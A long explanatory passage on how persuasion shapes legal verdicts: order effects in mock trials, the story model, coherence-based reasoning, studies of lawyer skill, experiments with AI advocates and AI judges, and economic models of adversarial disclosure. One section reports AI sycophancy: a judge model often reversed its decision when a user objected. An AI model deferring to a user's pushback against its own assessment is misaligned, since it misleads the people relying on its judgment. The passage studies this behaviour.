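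An opening statement can influence jurors in much the same way, because it tells them what to look for before they hear any evidence. Engel and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Wells, Wrightsman and Miene, in which the defence won more acquittals when it made its opening statement early instead of after the prosecution's case. They also cite a 1990 study by Kassin and colleagues, in which people watched an ambiguous piece of evidence and heard a lawyer explain it either beforehand or afterwards. The explanation had more influence on people who enjoy thinking hard when it came beforehand, and on the others when it came afterwards. If this holds generally, the same order could produce primacy in one juror and recency in another.

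An apparent advantage from speaking first or second can also come from being the only side to address the opposing evidence. In a 1962 experiment by Insko, some of the lawyers' statements addressed that evidence and others ignored it. The second speaker had an advantage when only the second speaker addressed it, and the first speaker had an advantage when only the first did so and participants knew from the start that the facts were in dispute.

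How often people give a judgment also matters, but it doesn't explain all the results. In 1998, Kerstholt and Jackson found recency whenever people estimated the probability of guilt after each witness. When people judged only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information. This agrees fairly well with Qiao and Lagnado. In Bonn, however, people who gave a single verdict at the end also showed recency, and asking others halfway through which way they were leaning did not change the effect.

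A likely reason is how people saw the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado showed all four pieces in a block together, so readers could compare them before answering. The Bonn participants saw each item once and could not go back, which may have led them to revise as they went, as Hogarth and Einhorn predicted. Jurors listening to testimony are closer to the Bonn participants, though those who can take a transcript into the jury room are closer to the people who judged in blocks.

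The leanings in Bonn show how thoroughly later evidence can overturn an early view. The figures below come from a statistical model of the second study, for participants who stated a leaning:

| First half of the evidence | Leaned towards conviction halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Final convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only incriminating | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
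| Only exculpating | 12% | 64% | 58% |

People who had heard only the prosecution's side by the halfway point leaned most towards conviction then, but convicted least often at the end. Engel and colleagues interpret this as a correction for the one-sided start. If so, people overcorrected, since all three groups had the same evidence by the end and should have agreed.

Preliminary judgments can also make the correction larger. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave 120 people in Poland summaries of six real criminal cases, each with one part that pointed to guilt and another that pointed to innocence. For half the cases, participants rated guilt after the first part as well as at the end. Their final ratings in those cases tended to move further towards whatever the second part supported than when they had read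 the first part without rating it. Something similar may happen in real jury rooms. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes research in which jurors who discussed a case partway through gave more weight in their verdict to the evidence they heard after the discussion. Several American states, including Arizona and Colorado, have relaxed the ban on such discussions.

The Polish participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Whichever part came last had more influence on the final rating. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between professions, so experience in court evidently doesn't prevent it, though the groups were small and a moderate advantage for judges could have gone unnoticed. Participants read the booklets in their own time, so nobody could check that they had kept to the order, but a follow-up in a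 laboratory found the same effect.

### When a rating moves but the verdict does not

In a study by Maegherman and colleagues, law students rated guilt about 10 points higher when the incriminating evidence came last, but they did not convict significantly more often. A high standard of proof may explain this. If everyone convicted only above a rating of 90, and ratings in each group followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about 4 percent would convict when the incriminating evidence came last and 3 percent when it came first. Groups of around 70 people are too small to reliably detect that difference.

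The students' real thresholds were probably lower and more varied, but order still matters most to a verdict when many jurors are close to their threshold. In the second Bonn study, order changed the verdicts. Conviction rates there ranged from about a third to more than half, so many people may well have been near their threshold. In a civil case, where the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not, a shift from 42 to 52 percent could change the outcome.

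Maegherman and colleagues had expected primacy. They thought students who had seen only one side's evidence would commit to a view, feel uncomfortable when the other side's evidence arrived, and discount it. But the students reported little discomfort and changed their ratings freely. They also didn't seem to notice the effect of order, since they did not rate the last items as more important than the earlier ones.

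Alternating the sides did not clearly reduce the effect of order either. Two further groups saw one incriminating and one exonerating item in each half. Their final ratings averaged 54.6 when the last item was incriminating and 42.7 when it was exonerating. This gap was at least as large as the one between the groups that saw all of one side first. Maegherman and colleagues combined the two alternating groups in their main comparisons, so they did not test this gap directly.

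### The first number in a sentencing hearing

Speaking last may not help when the first speaker has named a number. A prosecutor's sentencing demand can act as an anchor, a figure that pulls later estimates towards it. In a 2001 experiment by Englich and Mussweiler, German judges read about the same rape case with a prosecutor's demand of either 34 months or 2 months. The judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences averaging about 29 months, compared with about 19 months for the others.

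German defence lawyers demand a sentence after the prosecutor does. *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) found that the prosecutor's figure pulled the defence's figure towards it, and that the defence's figure then influenced the sentence. Speaking last may therefore help the defence less than a recency effect would suggest.

A defence lawyer might ask for 12 months if nobody else had named a figure, but for 20 after the prosecutor demands 36. A judge who settles halfway between the two demands would then give 28 months, instead of the 24 that a 12-month request would have produced. The prosecutor's demand affects the sentence both directly and by raising the defence's request. An advocate who responds second should therefore choose a figure before hearing the opponent's, as far as the procedure allows.

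### Telling a story instead of listing witnesses

A lawyer also decides how the facts within one side's case fit together. Thornton's lawyer could call an employee who describes three years of tolerated visits, then the police officer, then another employee who saw the manager's reaction when the visits began. Each witness would describe fragments from different times. The lawyer could instead present the same facts in the order they happened, starting with the tolerated visits, then the growing tension with the union, then the threat and the arrest.

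Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model to explain why this matters. (Nancy Pennington is not the Pennington who found primacy in 1982.) In their account, jurors use the evidence and their knowledge of how people behave to build a story about what happened, rather than adding up items of evidence one at a time. They learn from the judge what each possible verdict requires and choose the verdict that fits the story best. Jurors find a story more acceptable when it covers more of the evidence and is more coherent, and they are more confident in it when no rival story does as well.

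Their 1988 experiment changed the arrangement of each side's evidence in a murder case without changing the evidence itself. Each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events, or in witness order, as the witnesses had given it at trial. These were the conviction rates:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
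| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When both sides used the same arrangement, the conviction rate was similar whichever one it was (59 against 63 percent). When only one side told a story, the conviction rate was 78 percent if that side was the prosecution and 31 percent if it was the defence. This 47-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the two extreme orders in Bonn, although the cases differ too much for an exact comparison. As with repetition, an advocate probably gains most from a story when the opponent doesn't have one.

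Arranging the evidence well can also help the judge. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Pennington and Hastie found in 1992 that people who received the evidence as a narrative reached stronger and more confident conclusions, favoring the side with more evidence. A juror who understands how the facts connect can better see which ones matter. The risk is that the side with weaker evidence may have the better storyteller.

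Coherence is also a poor guide to probability. The store might explain the arrest through five events: the manager noticed idle staff, wrote the memo, asked a superior for advice, decided to apply the rule to all visitors, and then met Thornton. Each event makes the others easier to believe, and the story feels complete. But if each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A vaguer account, in which the manager wanted staff to get back to work, is more probable because fewer things have to be true.

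### How an early leaning changes the evidence

Jurors who are building a story may also change their view of the evidence to fit it, which psychologists call coherence-based reasoning. Jurors draw on the facts to reach a conclusion, but as it emerges, they also give more weight to facts that support it and less to facts that conflict with it, until the evidence and the conclusion agree. They usually don't notice themselves doing this.

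Engel and colleagues measured this by asking about the same kinds of evidence twice. Before learning about the trial, participants read short everyday scenes. In one, an eyewitness was 99 percent confident of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague, and participants rated how far this made it likely that the person had brought them. After reaching a verdict on the theft, they rated the eyewitness and other evidence from the case on the same scale. Their ratings moved towards their verdict by an average of 0.42 points on the 11-point scale in the first study and 0.57 in the second.

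These shifts were small, and about the same size whichever order people had seen. People gave the second ratings after the verdict, so the shifts may partly reflect justification after the fact. But similar changes occur before a verdict. *Justice at Risk?* summarises experiments in which people who knew about incriminating DNA evidence rated a later eyewitness identification as stronger and were more likely to find the defendant guilty. Researchers call this the bias snowball effect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites a study in which students' tentative verdicts affected their final ones.

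A juror can reasonably become surer that an eyewitness was right after learning that the DNA matches. The mistake is to use that extra confidence as further evidence against the defendant, because the DNA then counts twice. Suppose that the odds are even at first, the DNA evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the eyewitness has a ratio of 2, and an independent alibi has a ratio of 1/8. The correct odds of guilt are

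3 × 2 × 1/8 = 0.75

or 43 percent. If the DNA makes the eyewitness seem twice as strong, the juror calculates

3 × 4 × 1/8 = 1.5

or 60 percent, and now thinks the defendant is probably guilty.

Most of the recent mock trials found recency, although coherence-based reasoning might lead one to expect primacy, since the first side heard can shape the story. A 2016 study by Charman and colleagues, described by Maegherman and colleagues, suggests how both can happen. People read DNA evidence and an alibi in one order or the other. The first item changed how they evaluated the second, but the second had more influence on their overall judgment of guilt.

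Early information may have more influence when the judge regards its source as neutral. Maegherman and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Schünemann in which professional judges worked from the same case file. Those who had received more incriminating information before the trial were more likely to convict. Dutch judges also read a case file before the hearing, and most of its contents usually point towards guilt.

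## How much the choice of advocate matters

Some advocates sound more confident, explain better and tell a better story than others, and clients pay a great deal for the ones with a reputation for winning. These clients presumably expect the lawyer to change the result, but whether they are right is surprisingly hard to check.

### Why a win rate is not a measure of skill

The share of cases a lawyer wins is an imperfect measure of the lawyer's skill, because lawyers and clients choose each other and the share also depends on which cases the lawyer gets. Suppose that courts decide for the lawyer's side in 70 percent of strong cases and 30 percent of weak ones, whoever the lawyer is. A well-known lawyer who takes 80 strong cases and 20 weak ones will win 62 of them, while an equally good lawyer who takes 20 strong cases and 80 weak ones will win 38.

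The error can also be in the opposite direction, because clients in serious trouble have the most reason to look for an excellent lawyer. Researchers can adjust for the charge and the defendant's record, but not for facts missing from the court files, such as how believable the main witness is.

Randomly assigning cases to lawyers solves this problem because, over enough cases, every lawyer's clients will have equally strong claims on average. Differences in results that are too large to be due to chance must then come from the lawyers.

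### Public defenders in Las Vegas

Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Team leaders assigned the lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would fall on those dates. The data cover 11,866 felony cases and 76 lawyers. The age, sex and race of the defendants did not differ significantly from lawyer to lawyer, as one would expect if the assignment was random.

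Of all defendants, 39 percent went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of the office than for clients of one at the 10th. Some of that gap is probably luck, since each lawyer had only about 156 cases on average, but the variance between lawyers was about 2.5 times what chance alone would produce. If the 14 points come from rates that weren't corrected for chance, the true gap is probably nearer 11 points, which is still large.

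The effect on sentence length is less clear, because the article gives the gap between the same two percentiles as 1.2 months in its introduction but 5.8 months in its results. Its finding on experience is more consistent. Ten more years in the office was associated with sentences 1.2 months shorter, or 17 percent below the average of 7.2 months. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference.

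A follow-up paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), reports that adding the lawyer's identity to a model of sentence length doubles the variation the model explains. The model probably explained little to begin with, since similar models in the 2007 article explained only about a tenth of the variation.

Very little of this involved persuading a jury. The head of the office told Abrams and Yoon that far fewer than 5 percent of felony cases went to trial. The lawyers mainly negotiated with prosecutors, and experienced lawyers seem to have negotiated differently. Among clients who pleaded guilty, 74 percent pleaded to the original charge and the rest to a lesser one. Clients whose lawyer had ten more years of experience were 3.7 percentage points less likely to accept the original charge. A judge still passes sentence after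 a plea, so some courtroom advocacy remains, but the study cannot show how much it contributed.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied more serious cases. Since April 1993, Philadelphia has assigned every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to the public defenders. The other four get private lawyers appointed by a judge and paid by the county. The study covers 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

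Many defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment. Only 59.2 percent of those assigned to the public defenders still had one at their formal arraignment, because some hired their own lawyer and others had to switch when the office had a conflict of interest. In the other group, 15.5 percent had acquired a public defender. Defendants who switch may have unusual cases, so comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would again mix the effect of the lawyer with differences between cases.

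Anderson and Heaton instead compared people by their initial assignment and then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2 percent of those first assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, against 19.5 percent of those first assigned to public defenders. That is a gap of 6.7 points, but the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only 43.7 percent of defendants (59.2 − 15.5). The estimated effect of having a public defender is therefore

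6.7 ÷ 0.437 ≈ 15 points

The table gives their preferred estimates, which also adjust for the charges, the defendant's record and similar factors.

| Outcome | Defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder conviction | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% reduction) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (62%) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (24%) |
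| Conviction on any charge | 80.1% | No significant difference |
| Guilty plea to at least one charge | 28.1% | 21 points higher (a 76% increase) |

The life-sentence result is the most secure of these. The effect on murder convictions is only 5 points without the adjustments, which is not statistically significant, and even the adjusted 11-point effect would not be significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Anderson and Heaton also tried the method earlier researchers had used, which ignores the switching. With it, they found a reduction of only 5 points in life sentences and none in murder convictions, so the older method would have missed most of the effect.

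The public defenders seem to have got these results through guilty pleas. Their clients more often admitted a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and the life sentence that could follow. The public defenders may also have done better at trial. If 80 percent of each group end up with some conviction, and 49 percent of the public defenders' clients plead guilty compared with 28 percent of the other defendants, then the conviction rate among those who don't plead guilty is 61 percent for the public defenders' clients and 72 percent for the others. But the data cannot show whether public defenders argued better in court or were better at choosing which cases to take there.

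Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparing a case, which was $2,000 if the case went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They therefore earned more by going to trial but nothing for extra preparation. One appointed lawyer thought time with clients was "highly overrated". Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and could hire expert witnesses without asking a judge for the money. They also met their clients repeatedly, which helped when they had to persuade a frightened young man that a plea was his best option.

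Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as skilled at trial as the public defenders. If they were right, eloquence probably does not explain the difference. Working alone may also have made appointed lawyers too confident. One of them described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which lawyers come to believe their theory of the case is much stronger than it is. The natural remedy is criticism from a colleague.

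Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares codefendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer. Having a public defender reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22 percent and the length of prison sentences by 10 percent. Because codefendants usually face much the same investigation and witnesses, the strength of the prosecution's case is less likely to explain the difference.

### Better evidence or a better performance

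A lawyer can help a client by finding real evidence and explaining it so the judge understands it, or by making the existing evidence look stronger than it is. Both methods win cases, but they affect the accuracy of verdicts very differently.

In Thornton's case, a store lawyer who finds the manager's memo about lost working time lowers the odds of intimidation to 2 to 1, which is correct given the memo. A more gifted speaker might persuade the judge that the memo is 20 times as likely on the store's account as on the other side's, when the correct figure is six. The store would then win, even though the judge has learned nothing more about the manager.

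Finding evidence generally makes judgments more accurate, but it can mislead the judge if only one side does it. If the store can afford an investigator and Thornton cannot, the judge will hear about the memo but not about an email in which the manager complains about the union. A judge who does not allow for missing evidence will then lean too far towards the store. Most of the students in the experiments by Brenner and colleagues did not allow for it.

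The studies of real lawyers measure skill in preparation and presentation together, along with bargaining and the choice of which cases to try. They show that the lawyer matters, but they cannot show that judges or juries are misled by a good performance. The interviews in Philadelphia suggest that the difference comes mostly from preparation and investigation. Experiments that hold the evidence fixed can detect only skill in presentation. In Pennington and Hastie's murder trial experiment, rearranging the same evidence moved the conviction rate from 31 to 78 percent. That shows how much presentation can matter, but not how often real lawyers differ that much in their ability to tell a story.

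To separate the two within one study, a researcher could have several advocates argue the same cases from the same facts, and then tell some of them which arguments are best. It would be hard to get busy lawyers to do this hundreds of times, but language models can do it easily.

### Four AI advocates before twenty AI judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in every case, which Suttle and Lillis took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

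GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote several arguments for both sides of every case, with instructions to be honest and use no more than 300 words. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. It then decided the case as a court in the case's country would. The roughly 24,000 trials used 20 judge set-ups, ranging from small, openly available models to some of the strongest models of 2025.

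Chance decided which advocate argued which side, so the advocate's identity carried no information about the merits. If the arguments made no difference to the verdict, each advocate would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure how persuadable a judge is by how far the results for two advocates depart from an even split:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate. For an overall score, Suttle and Lillis add the gaps in wins for all six pairings of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

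Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, generally the weakest, between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. The lowest overall scores slightly overstate the real effect because the measure counts a gap in either direction. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that tossed a coin would still average about 0.04, half the lowest score in the study.

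A low score can also mean either that the judge formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or that it could not tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest overall score when it used minimal reasoning, and further tests suggest that it could not tell the arguments apart. Reversing the order of the two sides changed its verdict in 58 percent of trials, which is no more consistent than tossing a coin. Suttle and Lillis also had the judges decide each case without any arguments, then gave them the facts again with a single argument for the side they had rejected. GPT-5-nano switched sides 82 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in about a tenth of trials, and reversing the order changed 11 percent of its verdicts, so its low score more plausibly reflects its own view of the cases.

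Hearing from only one side had an especially large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed its answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials when it saw the facts and the opposing argument afresh, but in 55 to 66 percent when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for helpfulness to agree with the user. Adding an opponent largely removes the problem, because the model no longer has a single user's position to agree with.

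### Legal content or rhetorical form

Courts want judges to change a verdict when the better advocate raises a sound legal point. Suttle and Lillis therefore looked for signs of whether the content or the style of the arguments had changed the verdicts.

Half of the arguments came from advocates who had seen only the facts and the legal question. The other half came from advocates who had also seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, this help should narrow the gap between weak and strong advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant for any of them.

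They then had two of the advocates each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. Each advocate was tested with four judges, and the side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups. GPT-4o won 56 to 68 percent of these trials with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51 to 59 percent. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, gained more from being told what to argue, as one would expect if content matters. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), but their calculation treats the match-ups as independent. The four judges were deciding the same cases, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.004 would normally indicate.

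A third test compared American and Irish cases. Language models probably know American law better than Irish law, so advocates should differ more in the quality of their legal points when they argue American cases. As expected, the choice of advocate mattered more in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the test used only five cases from each country, so the particular disputes could explain the difference.

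Legal content seems to have played some part, but the study doesn't show how large. If missing arguments were the main reason GPT-4o lost, the summary should have closed much more of the gap. But GPT-4o may still have made poor use of the points it was given, which would be a weakness in legal reasoning, not just style.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when random picks would have matched on about 90. Like the AI judges, both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, but unlike the AI judges, neither ranked GPT-4o last. The AI judges may have responded to something that lawyers consider unimportant, or the graduates may have been too inconsistent for their choices to be a good measure of quality.

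Making more arguments helped advocates with some judges and hurt them with others. Advocates who made more arguments than their opponents won 55 to 59 percent of the time before the four judges from the Qwen family, but 43 to 45 percent of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. An advocate would therefore need to know which model was judging to exploit a preference for more arguments.

### Susceptibility is not error

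The 15 cases have no agreed right answer, so the study measures how much the choice of advocate changes a verdict, but not how often it makes the verdict wrong. A judge with a score of zero might give the same bad answer every time.

If the cases had right answers, the scores would limit the judge's accuracy. Suppose that chance decides which advocate defends the right answer, and that the judge sides with the stronger advocate 90 percent of the time. At best, the judge is right in every case where the stronger advocate defends the right answer. To reach 90 percent, the judge must also side with the stronger advocate in 80 percent of the cases where that advocate is wrong, so the judge is right at most 60 percent of the time overall. If the stronger advocate wins only 63 percent of the time, the judge's maximum accuracy is 87 percent.

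These ceilings apply only to questions on which judges are this persuadable. Suttle and Lillis expect a competent judge to answer easy legal questions correctly no matter who argues them, but they did not test such questions. They also did not test human judges, so their results don't show whether the models are more persuadable than the people they might replace.

### Human debaters against language models

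*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) compared human and AI advocates by having people debate either another person or a model, on randomly assigned sides. The models changed their opponents' opinions more than the human debaters did. But the human debaters worked under time limits and often had to defend views they did not hold. The person being persuaded was also the opponent, whose task differs from that of a judge listening to two advocates.

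Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, came closer to that situation. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side defends a motion and the other opposes it. Five independent raters, who weren't told who the debaters were, chose a winner for each debate and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

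The model won 51.2 percent of the time, which is too close to half to show that either side was better. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

The model only broke even despite its advantage in presentation, which suggests that a polished performance was not enough to win. That advantage may have been too small to matter, or the humans may have had strengths that the scores did not capture. The raters' opinions also tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether or not it was the model. The motions had no correct answers, so the study can detect persuasive skill but not whether it misled anyone. Developers have since released much stronger models, which might no longer be evenly matched with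 experienced debaters.

An advocate may not need to understand an argument well to win with it. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) studied informal debates between people and language models. The models changed the beliefs of both their opponents and the audience, but when tested on the same debates, they could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether a claim had any support. The models' own arguments may still have been good, since a speaker may argue well without being able to grade arguments. But the result suggests that a listener should not take a fluent case as a sign that the speaker has checked it.

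De Wynter and Yuan also found that people were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. This could put an AI advocate at a disadvantage against a human opponent, but it gives the judge no reason to prefer either side when both advocates are AI systems.

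## When the better persuader beats the truthful side

A skilled advocate can work for either side of a dispute, so skill alone doesn't determine how often judges believe the truth. Economists have looked for conditions under which argument between opponents corrects a judge's mistakes. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even an unsophisticated judge can manage with less prior knowledge and less suspicion about what each party has left out.

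### How opposed interests protect a naive judge

Suppose the judge in Thornton's case takes every document at face value and never wonders what is missing. The store produces the memo about lost working time, and the judge concludes that the manager wanted to save time. But suppose an email shows that the manager was planning to scare off the union. The judge's mistake hurts Thornton, so he produces the email and the judge sides with him. If the mistake had favoured Thornton, the store would have had the same reason to correct it. The judge never has to be suspicious, because any false conclusion harms one of the parties, and that party can correct it.

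Under Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure, at least one party must want the judge to know the truth, whatever it is. A lawsuit with one winner and one loser usually meets this condition, but two companies that sell the same risky drug may not, since neither wants a regulator to learn how risky it is.

The argument also needs several things to be true of the evidence and the judge:

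| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The party that a mistake would harm has the evidence to correct it | Only the store can read the manager's email |
| Parties can hide evidence but cannot invent it | A witness misremembers a conversation on purpose, and nobody else was there |
| Disclosure costs little | Finding and preparing the documents costs more than the claim is worth |
| **The judge recognises a decisive disclosure** | One toxicologist cites the study that settles the question, and the jury prefers the other toxicologist's manner |

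The assumption in bold fails when judges rely on cues instead of the evidence. Thornton's email is decisive because anyone can read it and see what it means. If only a specialist can see why a disclosure is decisive, the harmed party can reveal everything and still lose to a more confident or fluent opponent.

The other assumptions can fail even when the judge reasons perfectly. In most earlier models of competing advocates, all the advocates had the same information. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), the parties can find different evidence, and sometimes find none, so the judge cannot tell whether a silent party has nothing to show or is hiding something. Adding an opponent doesn't change what a party reveals if disclosure is free, but it leads each party to reveal less if disclosure is costly.

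Suppose the store has a document that would raise the judge's belief in its account from 50 to 60 percent, and preparing it costs as much as those 10 points are worth to the store. With no opponent, the store is indifferent between producing the document and staying silent. Now suppose Thornton can bring evidence too. The store's lawyers have seen their own document and think 60 percent is about right, so they expect Thornton's evidence, on average, to move a judge at 50 percent upwards, say to 53. Producing the document would now gain the store only 7 points, which is worth less than the cost of preparing it, so the store stays silent. The judge learns whatever Thornton reveals but may lose more from the store's silence, so a second advocate can leave the judge worse off even when the two want opposite verdicts.

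When hiding evidence is costly, the effect reverses and opponents encourage each other to disclose. Kartik and colleagues mention, as an example of such a cost, the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A similar problem can arise before anyone has evidence. According to *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, adding experts can harm the decision maker because each one then has less reason to pay for information. This can also happen when the experts are opposed.

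### Weighing merit against presentation

Most judges fall somewhere between recognising every decisive disclosure and recognising none. A simple model treats the verdict as a tug-of-war between merit and cues:

log-odds that the truthful side wins = (weight on merit × evidence lead) − (weight on cues × rival's presentational lead)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means an even chance, and odds of 2 to 1 are about 0.7. In Thornton's case the evidence favoured intimidation by 2 to 1, so if intimidation was the real motive and the judge gives merit a weight of 1, Thornton's evidence lead is worth about 0.7. His chance of winning then depends on how much the store's presentation is worth to the same judge:

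| Worth of the rival's presentational lead | Log-odds | Chance that the truthful side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.4 | −0.7 | 33% |

The better persuader becomes the favourite once the presentational lead is worth more than the evidence lead.

Even with no cues at work, Thornton loses a third of the time here. A judge who weighed the evidence perfectly would find for him every time, because 2 to 1 is still a lead. The losses come from error in judging how strong the evidence is. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, derive the same kind of curve for a court that perceives the strength of each side's case with some random error. If L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities of the evidence under each side's account, the first side wins with probability

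L₁^λ ÷ (L₁^λ + L₂^λ)

The number λ acts as the weight on merit. When λ is 0, the court chooses at random, and as λ grows, it comes closer to always choosing the better account. Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician Irving Good's view that people can notice a change in odds from even to about 5 to 4, but hardly anything smaller. That change is 0.22 in log-odds, so Thornton's whole lead amounts to about three noticeable steps.

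A judge who gives merit little weight can hurt the truthful side as much as a large presentational cue can. If the weight on merit is 0.3, the same evidence is worth 0.21. Thornton was ahead before despite his opponent's presentational lead of 0.35, but now he is behind, with a 46 percent chance of winning.

The SAT experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins suggests how much this weight can vary. If every student answered every problem, the earnings on easy problems imply that hearing the experts' reasons raised accuracy from 75 to 95 percent, or about 1.8 in log-odds. On hard problems, hearing the reasons did not improve accuracy, although the honest expert's answer was just as correct. In that case, even a slight difference in the experts' manner could decide which one students believed.

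The model oversimplifies by treating the two weights as separate. In the PCB trial, credentials counted for more when the testimony was technical, which suggests that the weight on cues can rise as the weight on merit falls.

Advocates also argue differently before a court that makes errors. Froeb and colleagues consider a dispute about damages in which everyone has the same evidence and each side offers an interpretation of it. If the court could rank the interpretations perfectly, an advocate who exaggerated would lose to an opponent who exaggerated slightly less, so both sides would end up offering the best interpretation. When the court makes errors, advocates benefit from exaggerating because the exaggerated claim sometimes wins.

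Suppose the evidence best supports damages of $100,000. The plaintiff claims $160,000 and the defendant offers $60,000, and the plaintiff's figure is 0.8 times as likely given the evidence. With λ at 1, the plaintiff wins 44 percent of the time, and the average award is

0.44 × $160,000 + 0.56 × $60,000 ≈ $104,000

The plaintiff loses more often than not, yet the average award is too high. Froeb and colleagues find a general pattern in which the bias favours the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at telling the two sides' interpretations apart, or as evidence accumulates. Counting wins can therefore miss part of the bias in disputes about amounts.

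### When effort can buy the verdict

Presentation is partly a matter of money and work. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, treat success in a lawsuit as the product of the true degree of fault and the effort each side invests. They use a contest function, a formula that economists first applied to lobbying and similar struggles. In the form given by Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, the truthful side's chance is

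F × xᵅ ÷ [F × xᵅ + (1 − F) × yᵅ]

where F is the weight of the truth on its side, x is its effort, y is the rival's effort, and α is how decisive effort is. Let F be 0.7 and α be 1. With equal effort, the truthful side wins 70 percent of the time. If the rival exerts three times the effort, the chance falls to

0.7 × 1 ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) = 0.7 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 44%

If α is 0.5, so that extra effort achieves less, the truthful side keeps a 57 percent chance against the same rival.

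This is the log-odds model in another form. Taking logarithms turns F into an evidence lead of 0.85 and the rival's tripled effort into a lead of 1.10, and the difference of −0.25 again corresponds to 44 percent. But because the parties choose their effort, the contest function can also predict when one side will try harder. If both have the same amount at stake and pay the same for effort, each side's best strategy is to spend as much as the other, whatever the truth is, and the verdict then depends on merit alone. If the rival has three times as much at stake and α is 1, its best strategy is to exert three times the effort. A drugstore chain that fears fifty similar lawsuits could easily be in that position against one union representative.

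Osório and Luppi object that in this formula enough effort can overcome any weakness in a case. In their alternative, a fixed share of each side's argument is sound, and the opponent can exploit the rest:

chance = [a × x + (1 − b) × y] ÷ (x + y)

Here a is the share of the truthful side's arguments that are sound, and b is the same share for the rival. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the truthful side wins 65 percent of the time when both sides try equally hard, and 52.5 percent when the rival tries three times as hard. However hard the rival tries, the truthful side wins at least 40 percent of the time, because 40 percent of the rival's arguments are unsound and a larger case gives the truthful side more of them to use against the rival.

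Which formula fits better depends on whether anyone exposes the weak points in a way the judge can follow. If a lawyer catches the store's manager contradicting the memo, the store's own testimony counts against it. But a judge may not understand a flaw in a statistical model even after long cross-examination, and then Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula is probably closer to what happens.

### Whether the advantages cancel

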